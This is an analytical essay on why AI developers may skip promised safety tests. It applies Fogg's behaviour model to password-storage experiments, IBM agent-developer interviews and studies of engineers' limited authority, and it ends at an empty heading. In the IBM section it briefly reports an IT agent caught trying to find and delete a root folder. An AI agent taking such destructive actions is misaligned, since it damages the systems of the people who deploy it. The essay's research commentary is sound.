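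Nguyen and colleagues also reviewed 24 studies of sanctions and picked out bug bounties, payments to people who find and report flaws, as a promising reward. They plan to test the theory by giving AI developers hypothetical scenarios with and without rewards and sanctions. A positive result would show only what developers say they would do. Bounties are also an odd match for getting developers to document their own decisions, since they pay people to find flaws.

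### What a request does

The request for security could have worked in several ways that are distinct in Fogg's model, so its success doesn't necessarily show that it acted as a prompt or support the model.

In a pilot for the 2017 study, students who had not been asked for security finished the task and then opened a survey with questions about password storage. Some of them went back and added security without being told to, so they evidently had the skill. In Fogg's terms, the survey may have been a signal, meaning a plain reminder, although a student could also have taken it as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

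Such hints affect motivation. When a client asks for security, a programmer who wants a good review has a reason to spend time on it. Programmers can also learn from the request. Of the 20 students who were not asked for security, eight did not know that hashing and salting were important, and three said they had prioritized getting the page to work.

Or the request may have changed the task. "Write a registration page" and "write a registration page that stores passwords securely" are different behaviours by Fogg's standard. Ten freelancers said that security belonged in the client's job description, and one complained, "I cannot find it in requirements". On this view, the programmers who were not asked for security did the job they were given, so there is no failure for the model to explain. An experiment could separate these effects by asking one group a neutral question about how the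 passwords will be stored, telling another about the client's last data breach, and giving a third a contract clause on secure storage.

The difference matters for AI developers because a published commitment already makes a safety test part of the job. Programmers do more when somebody states a requirement, but that does not explain why a company would ignore a requirement it has stated itself. A closer parallel is the programmers who were asked for security and didn't deliver it, who made up eight of the 20 students and eight of the 21 freelancers. Six of those eight students never made an attempt and blamed technical difficulties, and the other two tried and failed. Most of the eight freelancers chose a method that does not work. These seem to be failures of ability, often of knowledge, more than of motivation. But a written requirement can also go unnoticed. The freelancer who offered,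 "If you want, I can store the encrypted password", had instructions that already asked for secure storage.

### The same task with an AI assistant

Programmers can now ask an AI assistant to write the secure code, which should make the task much easier. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the password task with 80 freelancers in four groups of 20. They told one group to store passwords securely, one to use an AI tool of their choice and one to do both, and gave the last group neither instruction. If a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for a secure version. The table gives each group's average score out of 7.

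| Instruction at the start | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Asking for security worked, as it had before. Of the 40 freelancers who were not asked for it at the start, 32 submitted plain-text solutions, compared with 9 of the 40 who were asked. Telling freelancers to use AI did not help by itself. The group given only that instruction scored lowest, though the difference between it and the group given neither instruction was not statistically significant.

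Yardim and colleagues also argue that AI helps once security is part of the task, because among participants given both instructions, those who used AI scored significantly higher. This argument is less convincing because participants chose whether to use AI. Six of the seven who ignored the instruction to use it also submitted plain-text solutions, and they might well have missed both instructions through careless reading.

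The group given neither instruction had the highest average final score, so it may be better to prompt programmers once the page works and they have only one thing left to do. However, the researchers sent a second request only to people who had stored plain text. Those who had used a weak hash in the first version were not asked again, which held down the averages of the groups that had been asked at the start. The researchers also sent the second request after checking the database, so they were responding to a known defect.

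In a smaller laboratory study for the same paper, one student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and used all of its suggestions except a secure hash function. Another student, who also had not been asked for security, looked up current guidance and produced the only solution in the study to score 7. An outside prompt is evidently not always necessary, unless the word "password" counts as one.

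### Reminders inside the tools

*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examined real conversations between programmers and ChatGPT. In 69 of them, ChatGPT brought up security without a direct request, and in 14 of these the programmer asked more about it. Many mentions were vague, such as a closing line about keeping privacy and security in mind. The other programmers didn't necessarily ignore the advice, because they could have copied secure code without asking another question.

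Warnings about a specific flaw seem to work better. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an online experiment by Gorski and colleagues with 53 programmers, in which 73% of those who received a security warning with advice improved their insecure code. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave freelancers an assistant rigged to recommend MD5. Of those notified that the recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak solution and were often confident in their choice. A reminder could do little for them because they wrongly thought the solution was secure.

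There is less evidence on checklists. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) tested whether writing a specification first would lead programmers to store passwords securely, and concluded that giving developers lists of requirements is not working. It recommends fitting the task to the developer instead, much as Fogg would. No published experiment appears to have tested release checklists or automatic reminders to run evaluations at a company that builds AI models.

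The closest equivalent in AI development is Farsight, a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. As they write, an alert symbol shows how risky the application might be. Clicking it shows news reports of similar applications that went wrong, along with possible uses and harms generated by a language model. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *FARSIGHT*, first interviewed ten Google employees who wrote such instructions. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing them, but none of the other six said so.

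They then tested Farsight on 42 more people recruited through Google. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms that an email summariser might cause. Fourteen people then practised on another application with Farsight, 14 with a version called Farsight Lite and 14 with a written guide. Finally, each person listed harms for an article summariser without help. On average, Farsight users named 2.4 more harms than at the start, Farsight Lite users named 3.0 more, and those who had used the guide named 0.1 fewer.

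Seven judges rated the extra harms, on average, about as likely and as severe as the earlier ones, so people were not padding their lists with trivial harms. But the judges agreed with one another only slightly, and four of them had helped write the paper.

Farsight improved people's ability to think of harms, at least for a few minutes afterwards. The researchers had already supplied the prompt by instructing everyone in the study to list as many harms as possible, and the final task took place without the alert. The experiment does not show whether an engineer with a deadline would click on the symbol, or would change anything after reading about the harms. Wang and colleagues note that this version of Farsight does not help people mitigate the harms it shows them. A developer could therefore use it as intended and still release the same application.

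### A diagnosis from interviews

Experiments like these start with a factor that the researchers have chosen. *DASP* instead asked practitioners what stood in the way of good security and what would help. It interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists, using a version of COM-B adapted to software. This version replaces physical capability, which matters little in programming, with technical skills and non-technical ones, such as being able to discuss a security incident with everyone it affects.

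The interviews produced 33 things that encourage developers to adopt security practices, in seven categories. Some would easily fit Fogg's model, such as knowing how to apply a security patch. Others are about the people around the developer. For example, colleagues who take security seriously remind a developer why the extra effort is worthwhile, which *DASP* treats as social opportunity. *DASP* classes a tool that fits into the daily routine and warns of risks as technical opportunity, though Fogg would call the warning a prompt.

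In the most telling example, developers feel frustrated when managers do not support them in putting security before other tasks. Under Fogg's model, this would count as low motivation in the developer, and *DASP* classifies it that way too, but the manager has to fix it. The password experiments could not have detected this problem because none of them included a manager.

*DASP* offers possible causes but does not test them. The engineers came from the researchers' professional contacts, and they were explaining behaviour that nobody had observed. Such self-reports can be unreliable. In the 2019 experiment, 30 of the freelancers said that they stored passwords securely without being told to, but 14 of them had handed in an insecure first version.

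### From one programmer to a release

The experiments support Fogg's model best on prompts. People who could have done the work often did not do it until somebody asked, and this held for students, freelancers and company developers, with and without AI. The evidence on ability is weaker but also supports the model. Motivation remains almost untested, because nobody paid programmers for security or made them care about it more. No experiment varied all three factors at once, so the results can't show that all three have to coincide.

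In these experiments, the programmer who received the request also wrote the code, usually within a day or a few days, and needed nobody's permission. The 2019 freelancers took a median of about three hours to add security after a follow-up request. By contrast, an AI developer's promised evaluation may need specialists, computing power and a place in the schedule, and the engineer who receives the reminder may control none of these.

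The client in these experiments also differed from a manager who could ask for a safety test at an AI company. The client wanted secure passwords, said so, and could check the database to see whether they were stored in plain text. The manager may be the one whose launch the test would delay, and outsiders may never learn that nobody ran it. The client also had no reason to fear the result, because hashing passwords does not produce bad news. A test for dangerous abilities can, and the company may then have to postpone the release.

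## Thirty-five developers of AI agents at IBM

The password experiments left out managers, other teams and most of the pressures of a release. Interviews can cover these, although they rely on what people say about their own work. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*, asking about the risks of the AI agents they were building. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out using other software, often with little supervision. One agent in the study answered questions about credit cards. Another did IT work, and a cybersecurity team caught it "trying to find and delete root folder".

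The developers talked about what they did with risks they already knew of, and what got in the way. The study is not about published commitments, and nobody asked them whether IBM had promised a particular test or whether their team had skipped one. The obstacles they described can still be compared with Fogg's three factors.

### An hour of questions

Before the interview, each developer was given a list of eight principles, such as fairness and accountability, and chose the three most concerning for their product. They then rated how relevant the risks under those principles were. In the interview, the developer introduced the product and then, for each principle, recalled a recent team discussion of a related risk. Next, the developer ranked five risks that the researchers had drawn at random from those the developer had rated relevant.

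The last exercise was a bow-tie diagram. The developer started with a risk that the team had tried to reduce, put it in the middle with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then added the measures the team had taken against each cause and consequence. If the risk was a leak of customer data, one cause might be an agent with access to too many databases, and limiting that access would be a preventive measure.

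Lee and colleagues report how many developers raised each theme. These counts don't measure how common a problem was, because a developer who never mentioned time pressure may still have been short of time. All 35 had worked on reducing risks, so the study has no comparison with people who did nothing. IBM had an AI ethics board, which many companies lack. Lee conducted every interview and coded the transcripts with two other people, and all three worked at IBM at the time. They discussed the coding with co-authors from outside the company, but some developers may have held back when interviewed by a colleague.

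### Awareness in place of a prompt

The study's questions follow a framework of awareness, motivation and ability. *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)*, by Das, Faklaris and colleagues (2022), uses these three factors to review why ordinary computer users ignore expert advice such as turning on two-factor authentication. People may not know about a threat or its remedy, may not want to act, or may not be able to. Das and colleagues say that Fogg's model and a model of how people respond to warnings "strongly inspired" the factors. Sauvik Das also co-wrote the IBM study.

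They replaced Fogg's prompt with awareness because security precautions differ from most other behaviour. The benefit of a precaution is avoiding a future harm that might never have happened anyway, the threat is hard to picture, and the user is usually trying to do something else. People often need to hear about a precaution many times before they take it, so the prompt just before the action is only the last of a series. Awareness is the understanding that builds up over that series. Much of this also applies to a developer whose main job is to get an agent working.

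The change helps account for an engineer who has never heard of a risk. Fogg's model has no obvious place for that engineer, who would probably count as unmotivated although information might be all they need. The framework separates ignorance from indifference. But it handles forgetting worse, since it has no separate category for an engineer who knows about a risk, wants to test for it, has the time, and forgets. Das and colleagues list warnings and notifications among the influences on awareness, and they cite a brain-imaging study in which people's compliance with unchanging warnings fell sharply over three weeks. A reminder that appears with every release could lose its effect in the same way.

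They also say that the framework is not empirically validated. Lee and colleagues used it to organise their questions, so their results can't confirm it.

None of the main barriers in the IBM study is a missing reminder, but this is poor evidence that reminders don't matter there. Lee asked about risks that a team had discussed or tried to reduce, so something had already brought those risks to the team's attention, and a developer can hardly report a test that nobody thought of. The password experiments revealed the effect of a request only because some programmers didn't receive one.

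### The risks at the top of the list

The appendix to *The Perils of Agency* lists five risks for each of the 35 developers, apparently in order of rank. Sixteen developers had a leak of confidential information among their five, and 13 of them ranked it first. Fourteen had "incomplete AI agent evaluation", the difficulty of testing an agent properly, and of these, four ranked it first and four ranked it second.

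The developers mostly explained their rankings by what a risk would do to the product. Fourteen mentioned how well the agent performed its task, 13 whether people would use it, and 12 how bad a failure would be once the agent was running. Eleven mentioned regulation, and nine mentioned clients' concerns or current business goals. One developer ranked leaks of personal data high because "clients are always concerned" about them. Another gave a low rank to the risk that an attacker would exploit misplaced trust in the agent, because that was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

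Product success understandably governed the ranking, since the team that built an agent will soon hear about it if the agent fails at its task or a client rejects it. In Fogg's terms, this gives developers something definite to fear. That fear can still motivate good safety work, because a leak of customer data harms IBM as well as the customers. It is less reliable as a motive when a risk would harm outsiders without affecting the product's sales.

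Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to wider effects such as job losses. The rankings are weak evidence for this, because only three of the 35 developers chose human, social and environmental wellbeing as one of their three principles, and the others could not have been asked to rank job losses or environmental damage. Of those three, one ranked job losses fourth and all ranked environmental damage fourth or fifth, but one ranked the agent's effect on human agency first. The other 32 developers' not choosing the principle is better evidence, though it is also open to question because the researchers had asked what was most concerning for the product.

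### Important, but is anyone working on it?

Nine developers considered how hard a risk would be to reduce. They tended to rank a risk higher when they did not know how to reduce it, and lower when the remedy looked simple. This seems to go against Fogg's model, from which one might expect them to put difficult risks aside. One developer gave priority to leaks because an agent can leak information in many unpredictable ways and the remedy "is not fully understood yet".

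This is not a problem for Fogg's model, because the researchers asked developers to rank risks by importance, and ranking a risk is different from acting on it. A risk may rank high because nobody knows where to start on it. A risk with an easy remedy may rank low because the team has already dealt with it. One developer, for example, ranked mistakes in the agent's use of its tools last, after the team had adopted a method that helps prevent them and larger models had made them rare.

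Fogg's model makes no clear prediction about such risks. A developer who doesn't know how to stop a leak is more afraid of it, which raises motivation, but also finds the work harder, which lowers ability. Whether the developer acts depends on which effect is larger. For the bow-tie diagram, developers chose risks that their teams had tried to reduce. Lee and colleagues could have checked whether the developers had ranked these risks near the top, but they do not report this.

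### Sorting the barriers by factor

The next table shows how many developers mentioned each barrier and how Lee and colleagues classified it. The last two columns are a separate attempt to apply Fogg's model to their results, since they did not use his categories. A developer can be counted in several rows.

| Barrier | Developers | Place in the study | Place in Fogg's model | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
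| Extra engineering work | 22 | Motivation | Ability | Good |
| Limited ownership of the risk | 15 | Motivation | Any of the three | Poor |
| Loss of agent performance | 12 | Motivation | Motivation | Good |
| Competing business priorities | 10 | Motivation | Motivation of whoever sets the priorities | Partial |
| Time pressure | 9 | Motivation | Ability | Good |
| Extra computing cost | 6 | Motivation | Ability | Good |
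| Another team's different priorities | 6 | Motivation | The other team's motivation | Poor |
| Unreliable safety measures | 17 | Ability | Ability or motivation | Partial |
| No mature safety measures | 13 | Ability | Ability | Poor |
| No good way to assess risks | 10 | Ability | Ability | Poor |
| No established practice or expertise | 9 | Awareness | Ability | Partial |

The most common barrier was that safety measures make an agent more complicated and need maintenance as new attacks appear. Fogg would count the time and mental effort this takes under ability. The framework behind the IBM study counts them under motivation, on the grounds that people refuse to act when an action seems to demand too much for its benefit. Time pressure and computing costs also fall under ability in Fogg's model and motivation in the study's framework. A reader who knew only the study's headings could therefore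 conclude that IBM's developers mainly lacked motivation, when sorting the same barriers under Fogg's headings would show much more evidence of low ability.

The counts can't settle this, but giving a team more time might. If a team with an extra week spends it on safety work, time was probably what it lacked. But one developer said their team had limited engineering capacity and "prioritized other functionalities first", so that team might have spent an extra week on more functions.

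The loss of performance is easier to classify. Many safety measures restrict what an agent can do, and one developer complained that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent becomes. Developers want to build something useful, and these restrictions conflict with that goal. This barrier applies less directly to evaluations, because testing an agent doesn't make it less useful. But a bad result may force the team to restrict the agent, and a team that expects this has a reason not to test.

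These barriers may not all explain inaction. The interview guide asked about the challenges and trade-offs of measures that a team had applied, so some of the 22 developers who mentioned engineering work may have been describing the effort behind a measure they had gone ahead with.

Lee and colleagues suggest raising developers' motivation with stories about the people an agent might harm and with examples of products that colleagues have improved. Security research provides some support for the second idea. Das and colleagues describe an experiment with 50,000 Facebook users in which people were more likely to look into optional security tools after learning how many of their friends used them. But a developer at work can't respond to a good example as freely as a Facebook user can. Lee and colleagues accept this, and say that such methods work only if leaders treat reducing risks as just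 as important as commercial goals.

### A risk that belongs to nobody

Fifteen developers described risks they did not think were theirs to handle, because another team had built the relevant component or because the risk fell outside their job. One, who said "I'm the tech guy", would make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible but considered anything beyond that "the organization's responsibility" and regulation "not really my concern".

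*The Perils of Agency* treats this as a problem of motivation, as does the framework it uses, in which home users who think security is the service provider's job lack the motivation to protect themselves. This explanation fits home users fairly well, since they could turn on two-factor authentication whatever they think of the provider. It also seems right for the self-described tech guy, who could presumably have raised a regulatory problem with somebody.

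It does not work for another developer in the study, whose agent relied on a tool with a security flaw. The tool belonged to a different team, and fixing the flaw was "not a priority for them". The developer's own team cared enough to look for a workaround but did not control the code. In Fogg's model, the developer's team had low ability and the tool's owners had low motivation. Engineers can also lack authority over work that is officially theirs, which is a separate problem.

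Unclear ownership can also remove the prompt. One IBM agent combined parts from several teams, which made it hard to say who was responsible when something went wrong. If two such teams each assume the other will red-team the finished agent, neither gets a reminder to do it, even if both have the time and desire.

So the same barrier can lower motivation, lower ability or leave nobody to prompt, and the remedy is likely to be the same each time. If IBM names an owner for the red-team exercise, that person gets a reason to do it, probably gets access to the code, and becomes the obvious person to remind. If the exercise then goes ahead, nobody could tell which factor had been missing.

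A more basic difficulty is that Fogg's model explains the behaviour of a particular person. Until somebody decides who should run a test, an investigator does not know whose motivation and ability to assess. The investigator could interview every developer on both teams, find all of them willing and able, and still not have explained why the test never happened. Theories of shared responsibility start with the question of who should act, which has to be settled before Fogg's model can be applied.

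### When there is no good test to run

Ten IBM developers struggled to assess their agents' risks because they lacked a usable test, which is a different problem from failing to run one. One, who was building an agent for legal and compliance work, said there was "almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect". Another could not get enough examples from the client's own business to test on. A third pointed out that unexpected things happen once an agent is in real use, so a good result in a controlled test may not mean much.

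Thirteen developers said that agents were too new for mature safety measures to exist, and 17 worried that the available measures were unreliable. Many of these measures use a second language model to check the first, which one developer described as "introducing another point of failure". Another had added a disclaimer about possible mistakes but called this "just giving up".

All of this would count as low ability in Fogg's model, but that label is little help in finding a remedy. The Fogg Behavior Model's *Ability* page gives three ways to make a behaviour easier: train people, give them a tool, or scale the behaviour back. Training requires somebody who knows how to do the work, and a company can't provide a tool that doesn't exist.

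Fifteen of the developers had instead made their agents less adaptable, for example by replacing free planning with a fixed series of steps. This is better than shortening a red-team exercise and calling it complete, because a more predictable agent leaves less to test, but it also removes some of what made the agent worth building.

Other research suggests that teams outside IBM also lack good methods. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how people evaluate products built on language models, cites earlier work in which many teams had no effective methods "beyond basic health checks". It also cites a study of people who evaluate computer-generated text. In that study, 54% believed in using as many metrics as possible despite knowing their limitations, and 71% trusted manual inspection over automated methods.

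Red-teaming has similar problems. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed practitioners, most of whom trusted human judgment more than automatic scoring. To check their results, one hired workers online, while others relied on students or collaborators. The practitioners had no rigorous criteria for choosing these people or designing the evaluation, so it is hard to say how good the checks were.

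A company that has promised a specific test can't easily use this defence, since the promise implies that the test is possible. The defence is even weaker if the company ran the same test on an earlier model. It is most plausible when the promise is broad and the system is new, as with a general commitment to evaluate agents before release. In that case, the honest course would be to report that no adequate test exists. An outsider who sees only a missing result can't tell whether the company had no adequate test or neglected to run one.

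### Developers who build on other people's models

The closest comparison outside IBM is with downstream developers, who build software on models someone else trained. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of them, surveyed another 86 people online, and classified 874 incidents from a public database of AI failures.

Concern was nearly unanimous. For instance, 97% of survey respondents rated risks in the data used to adapt a model as very or extremely important. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers' practice falls short of this concern, especially when they choose a model at the start of a project. Only five of the 18 interviewees described looking into a model's background for risks, and three described examining the contents of datasets. Fourteen described testing for safety later on, but the quality of the testing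 varied, and one just tried some randomly chosen questions.

The survey can't confirm this early gap because it covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded the early checks. Respondents rated themselves fairly well on the practices it covered. Safety testing averaged 3.07 on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 (a critical task), and the lowest average was 2.86, for collecting users' feedback about safety. These ratings are self-reported, so the true figures may well be lower.

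The obstacles resemble those at IBM. In the survey, 85% agreed that a lack of benchmarks and evaluation methods was a challenge, 83% said the same of a lack of staff, and 74% of a lack of money and time. 64% agreed that safety came at the expense of performance. Another common complaint was unclear rules, which Fogg would say leave the behaviour unspecified. One interviewee was told not to use "untrusted" software libraries but had no clear definition of the term, "so sometimes we need to decide by ourselves".

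Gao and colleagues let respondents rate every concern as important, and most of them did. The IBM developers had to put one risk above another, so their answers are probably better evidence of what a team would drop if it ran short of time. Neither study observed a team making that decision. About half of the incidents in the incident database involved unreliable models, but the interviewees had not necessarily built any of those systems, so the incidents do not show whether developers who worried about reliability had tested for it.

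## Engineers who see the risk but lack the authority to act

Some IBM developers thought that certain risks were another team's to handle. Engineers in a newer British study were in a more frustrating position: they recognised risks in the systems they were building and had safeguards in mind, but felt unable to put them in place. Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed them for a doctoral project at the University of Manchester, with Caroline Jay and Emily Collins as supervisors. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) posted the resulting paper in August as *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*. The university's announcement in September, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), gives its title as *Who Governs the Builders?*

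### Awareness without agency

The engineers worked at start-ups, large technology companies, financial and semiconductor firms, and universities. The study used grounded theory, a method in which researchers sort what people say into categories and build an explanation from them, instead of starting with a hypothesis. The central category was "ethical awareness without ethical agency", meaning that engineers know the right thing to do but can't act on it. The paper reports this for every participant, whatever their experience, employer or speciality. Its abstract does not give the number of participants, which matters because agreement among ten engineers would be much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred.

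The university's examples of the risks they recognised include inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain. These problems occur in ordinary AI products. Red-teaming a new model for dangerous abilities is more specialised, so the study is only indirect evidence about it.

Vlasceanu and colleagues name five things that stop awareness from affecting the product:

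- Responsibility is fragmented, because many engineers work on parts of a system far from its users.
- Companies leave ethics to tools and checkboxes.
- Leaders reward speed over rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down engineers' ethical motivation over time.
- Companies ask engineers for ethical judgments they have no training to make.

The last item partly conflicts with the paper's conclusion that more ethics training won't solve the problem. If engineers lack training for these judgments, training should help with that part. An article by Goldenkoff and Cech, which Stuff (2024) republished, gives some support for this. In their survey of more than 500 engineers, those who had studied ethics during their education were 52% more likely to have acted on an ethical issue. Those engineers may have cared more about ethics to begin with, though, and training doesn't give engineers control over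 a release.

### How a check becomes theatre

The paper's other key term, "compliance theatre", means that an organisation signals a commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it. The paper attributes this to tick-box procedures, deadlines and rewards for speed. An invented case shows how these could work together.

A company adds a fairness form to its release process. The product can't launch without the form, and the engineer who has to complete it has a deadline on Friday. Checking the product's fairness properly would take a week and might reveal a problem that delays the launch. The engineer's next promotion depends on launching products, so the engineer writes a sensible paragraph in twenty minutes and the manager approves it. The company can now show an auditor a completed form for every product.

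Fogg's model explains rather well how this can happen without anyone lying. The form is easy to complete, the engineer has a good reason to complete it, and the company's release process effectively prompts the engineer to do so, although this is the wrong behaviour to prompt.

One engineer in the Manchester study said that "all of the concerns are valid" but "none of them get raised". An engineer who never raises a concern doesn't find out whether the manager would have agreed. Vlasceanu says that raising concerns "costs you professionally", which in Fogg's terms lowers motivation. A lack of ethical agency therefore affects at least two groups of engineers, those who have no right to stop a release and those who could object but are afraid to.

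Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of AI workers polled by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist, and 40% cited fear of losing equity. A marketing firm's poll is weak evidence for such a high figure, but the reasons are plausible.

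### Ethics staff at technology companies

*Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), an earlier set of industrial case studies, found that developers had some ethical concerns but did not connect them to what they were building. They considered only physical harm relevant and thought their systems could not cause any, though one system could affect the diagnosis of memory illness. They could imagine some harmful effects but had no way to address them.

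By then, large technology companies had begun hiring people to deal with such problems. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom did this work or had done it. Product teams were usually friendly towards these workers, but less receptive when a recommendation threatened a launch date. One interviewee, called Sam in the study, summed up the response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

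Company goals made this worse. Managers judged teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, but a prevented harm is hard to count. Reorganisations were also so frequent that one intern had three bosses in three months, and they broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.

Without formal power, these employees had to persuade people one at a time, and some took personal risks to do so. Another interviewee, Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem just before or after a launch and then have to act as a whistleblower without protection. Ali and colleagues argue that such risks are greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. One interviewee said that ethics staff needed the authority to require changes before a launch.

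Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, looked at how staff who lack the authority to act gain influence. They interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Several interviewees had started with an optional review and asked team after team to take part, until leaders made it compulsory. Others built fairness measures into the software that engineers already used to compare versions of a product. Interviewees also learned to present ethical problems as matters of product quality or future regulation, because product teams already cared about those.

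Fogg would recommend much of this. The staff made the desired behaviour easier, attached it to an existing routine and appealed to motives people already had. But problems that fitted neither the quality argument nor the regulatory one got little attention. The study's title adapts "minimum viable product", the most basic version a team can release.

Such influence can also disappear quickly. One interviewee said an ethics team's work could be "wiped out overnight", and several had lost their jobs in layoffs. All Tech Is Human's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, a more recent essay, argues that the remaining ethics jobs are increasingly temporary advisory contracts with no power over what a company builds.

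### Do most engineers see the risk?

Interviews with a few dozen people can't show how common awareness is. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, including executives, product managers, developers, testers and privacy specialists. Participants came from Prolific, a paid survey platform, and sites such as Reddit, LinkedIn and Kaggle. Of the 411 who gave their location, 201 were in North America, 118 in Europe, 43 in Africa and only 16 in Asia.

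Familiarity with ethics principles differed between roles, but varied even more among people in the same role. Product managers and requirements analysts, who work out what a system should do, were generally more familiar with the principles than others and often led risk assessments. Developers were more likely to evaluate a model's outputs or check how well it worked for different groups of people, so the people who set the rules were often not the people who ran the checks. That division of labour is a good reason to investigate authority, but familiarity with a principle does not show whether a developer could stop a release.

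Some engineers don't see the problem. The University of Michigan reports that about a third of the engineers in a survey by Cech did not believe technology could be biased. The survey covered engineers in general rather than AI developers specifically. Still, it suggests that the Manchester study may have found universal awareness partly because of who agrees to be interviewed about ethics. Fogg is right to distinguish engineers who can't act from those who see no reason to.

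### Is authority a kind of ability?

A defender of Fogg's model can explain much of this without adding a category. Lack of time lowers ability, and professional punishment lowers motivation. Arguing against a team that wants to launch is social deviance, which Fogg listed under ability in 2009. Even a brilliant engineer can have very little ability in Fogg's sense at a hostile company, so the term is not an insult.

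The defender can also point out that engineers who lack authority can usually still act. They can appeal to a director, write to the board or contact a regulator. These steps are harder and riskier than asking a manager, but some people care enough to take them, which is the trade-off Fogg's curve describes. Sam's experience fits this well. Pressing loudly for more caution meant appealing to the company's leaders, which Sam called "a risky thing to do". On this view, authority is a resource like money, and lacking it makes an action harder rather than impossible.

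This account works well for objecting to a release but not for postponing one, because the right to postpone comes with a role. A court clerk may know what sentence a defendant deserves but cannot impose it. Similarly, an engineer cannot postpone a release just by declaring it postponed, however much they want the delay. They can only try to persuade someone who has the right to decide.

A defender of the model could reply that the engineer has zero ability to postpone the release, and that no amount of motivation can make up for that. This keeps the model consistent but is a poor guide to fixing the problem. None of Fogg's ways of making a behaviour easier gives an engineer the right to hold a release. Somebody has to grant that right, probably by giving up some of their own freedom to launch. Calling the problem "low ability" draws attention to the engineer and away from the person who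 could change the rule. COM-B would class the missing right under opportunity, which at least places it outside the engineer, but this doesn't identify who could grant it either.

The person with the authority to act may not even work for the same organisation as the engineer who sees the risk. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* argues that AI researchers often can't influence how their work ends up in military and surveillance systems, even when they are aware of the problem. An engineer whose manager sets the release date is in a simpler position, because someone in the same organisation could agree to change it.

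### One engineer and a release on Friday

Suppose an engineer wants to red-team a model and has the skills, software and computing power to do it. A release checklist reminds the engineer on Monday morning, but the manager has set the release for Friday.

If the test takes three days, Fogg's model predicts that the engineer will run it, and that is probably right. The manager's control over the date does not affect whether the engineer runs the test.

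If the test takes eight days, the engineer can't finish it before Friday's release. One diagnosis is low ability, which suggests making the test faster. The other is that the manager chose the release date and could postpone it. Both are accurate and predict an unfinished test, so this release can't show which is more useful.

Later releases might show whether the engineer lacked time or authority. Suppose the company buys software that cuts the test to three days. If time was the whole problem, the engineer should finish the test from then on. But if the manager sees testing as something to fit in before a launch, the manager may move the next release up to Wednesday, and the test will again be unfinished. The company could instead keep the slower test and rule that no model goes out until the engineer has completed it. If the rule works where the software failed, lack of authority was the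 better diagnosis. A defender of Fogg's model could correctly say that the rule worked by giving the engineer more time, but that time would have come from a change in who controlled the release date.

The people in charge may know that their companies take such shortcuts. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) cites a report by the consultancy EY in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. The figure covers AI deployment in general, so it can't show how often AI developers skip promised tests, but it suggests that reminding managers of the rules would not be enough.

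### When the result changes nothing

Suppose the three-day test goes ahead and shows that the model gives useful help to an attacker. The engineer reports this on Thursday, and the manager releases the model on Friday anyway. The engineer had the motivation, the ability and the prompt, and acted as Fogg's model predicts. The failure lies in a second behaviour, holding the model back or fixing it, which was up to the manager.

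Fogg's model can describe this second failure when applied to the manager. The engineer's report is the prompt, and the manager has the authority to act on it but may not want to, because their goals depend on the launch. If the manager needs a vice-president's approval, the same analysis applies to the vice-president. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president was willing to support the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

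Ahlawat and colleagues found this separation in practice. Ethics staff had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them, because fixes, unlike measurement, often conflicted with product goals. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, one scientist joined the preparations for a major launch and got the message "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think". Another interviewee, whose team had added a fairness measure to its company's testing software, said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Outside reviewers have similar trouble. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

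The table separates the steps in the invented case. The remedies are suggestions that none of these studies tested.

| Step | Who controls it | Possible remedy if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Running a test that fits before Friday | The engineer | Training, better tools or a reminder |
| Moving the release date | The manager | A rule that the test must finish before release |
| Acting on a bad result | The manager or a superior | A limit, set in advance, above which the model can't go out |
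| Objecting if nobody acts | The engineer | Protection from retaliation |

A company that promises only to run a test has promised the first step, which interferes least with a launch. It could keep that promise every time and still ignore the results.

The steps also affect one another. An engineer whose test results never change anything may reasonably stop running the test. Anyone who measured that engineer's motivation a year later would find it low and might recommend a talk on the importance of safety, even though the original problem was that the engineer lacked the authority to act on the results. Fogg's model describes a single moment, so an investigator would have to look at earlier releases to find that cause.

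### What engineers might leave out

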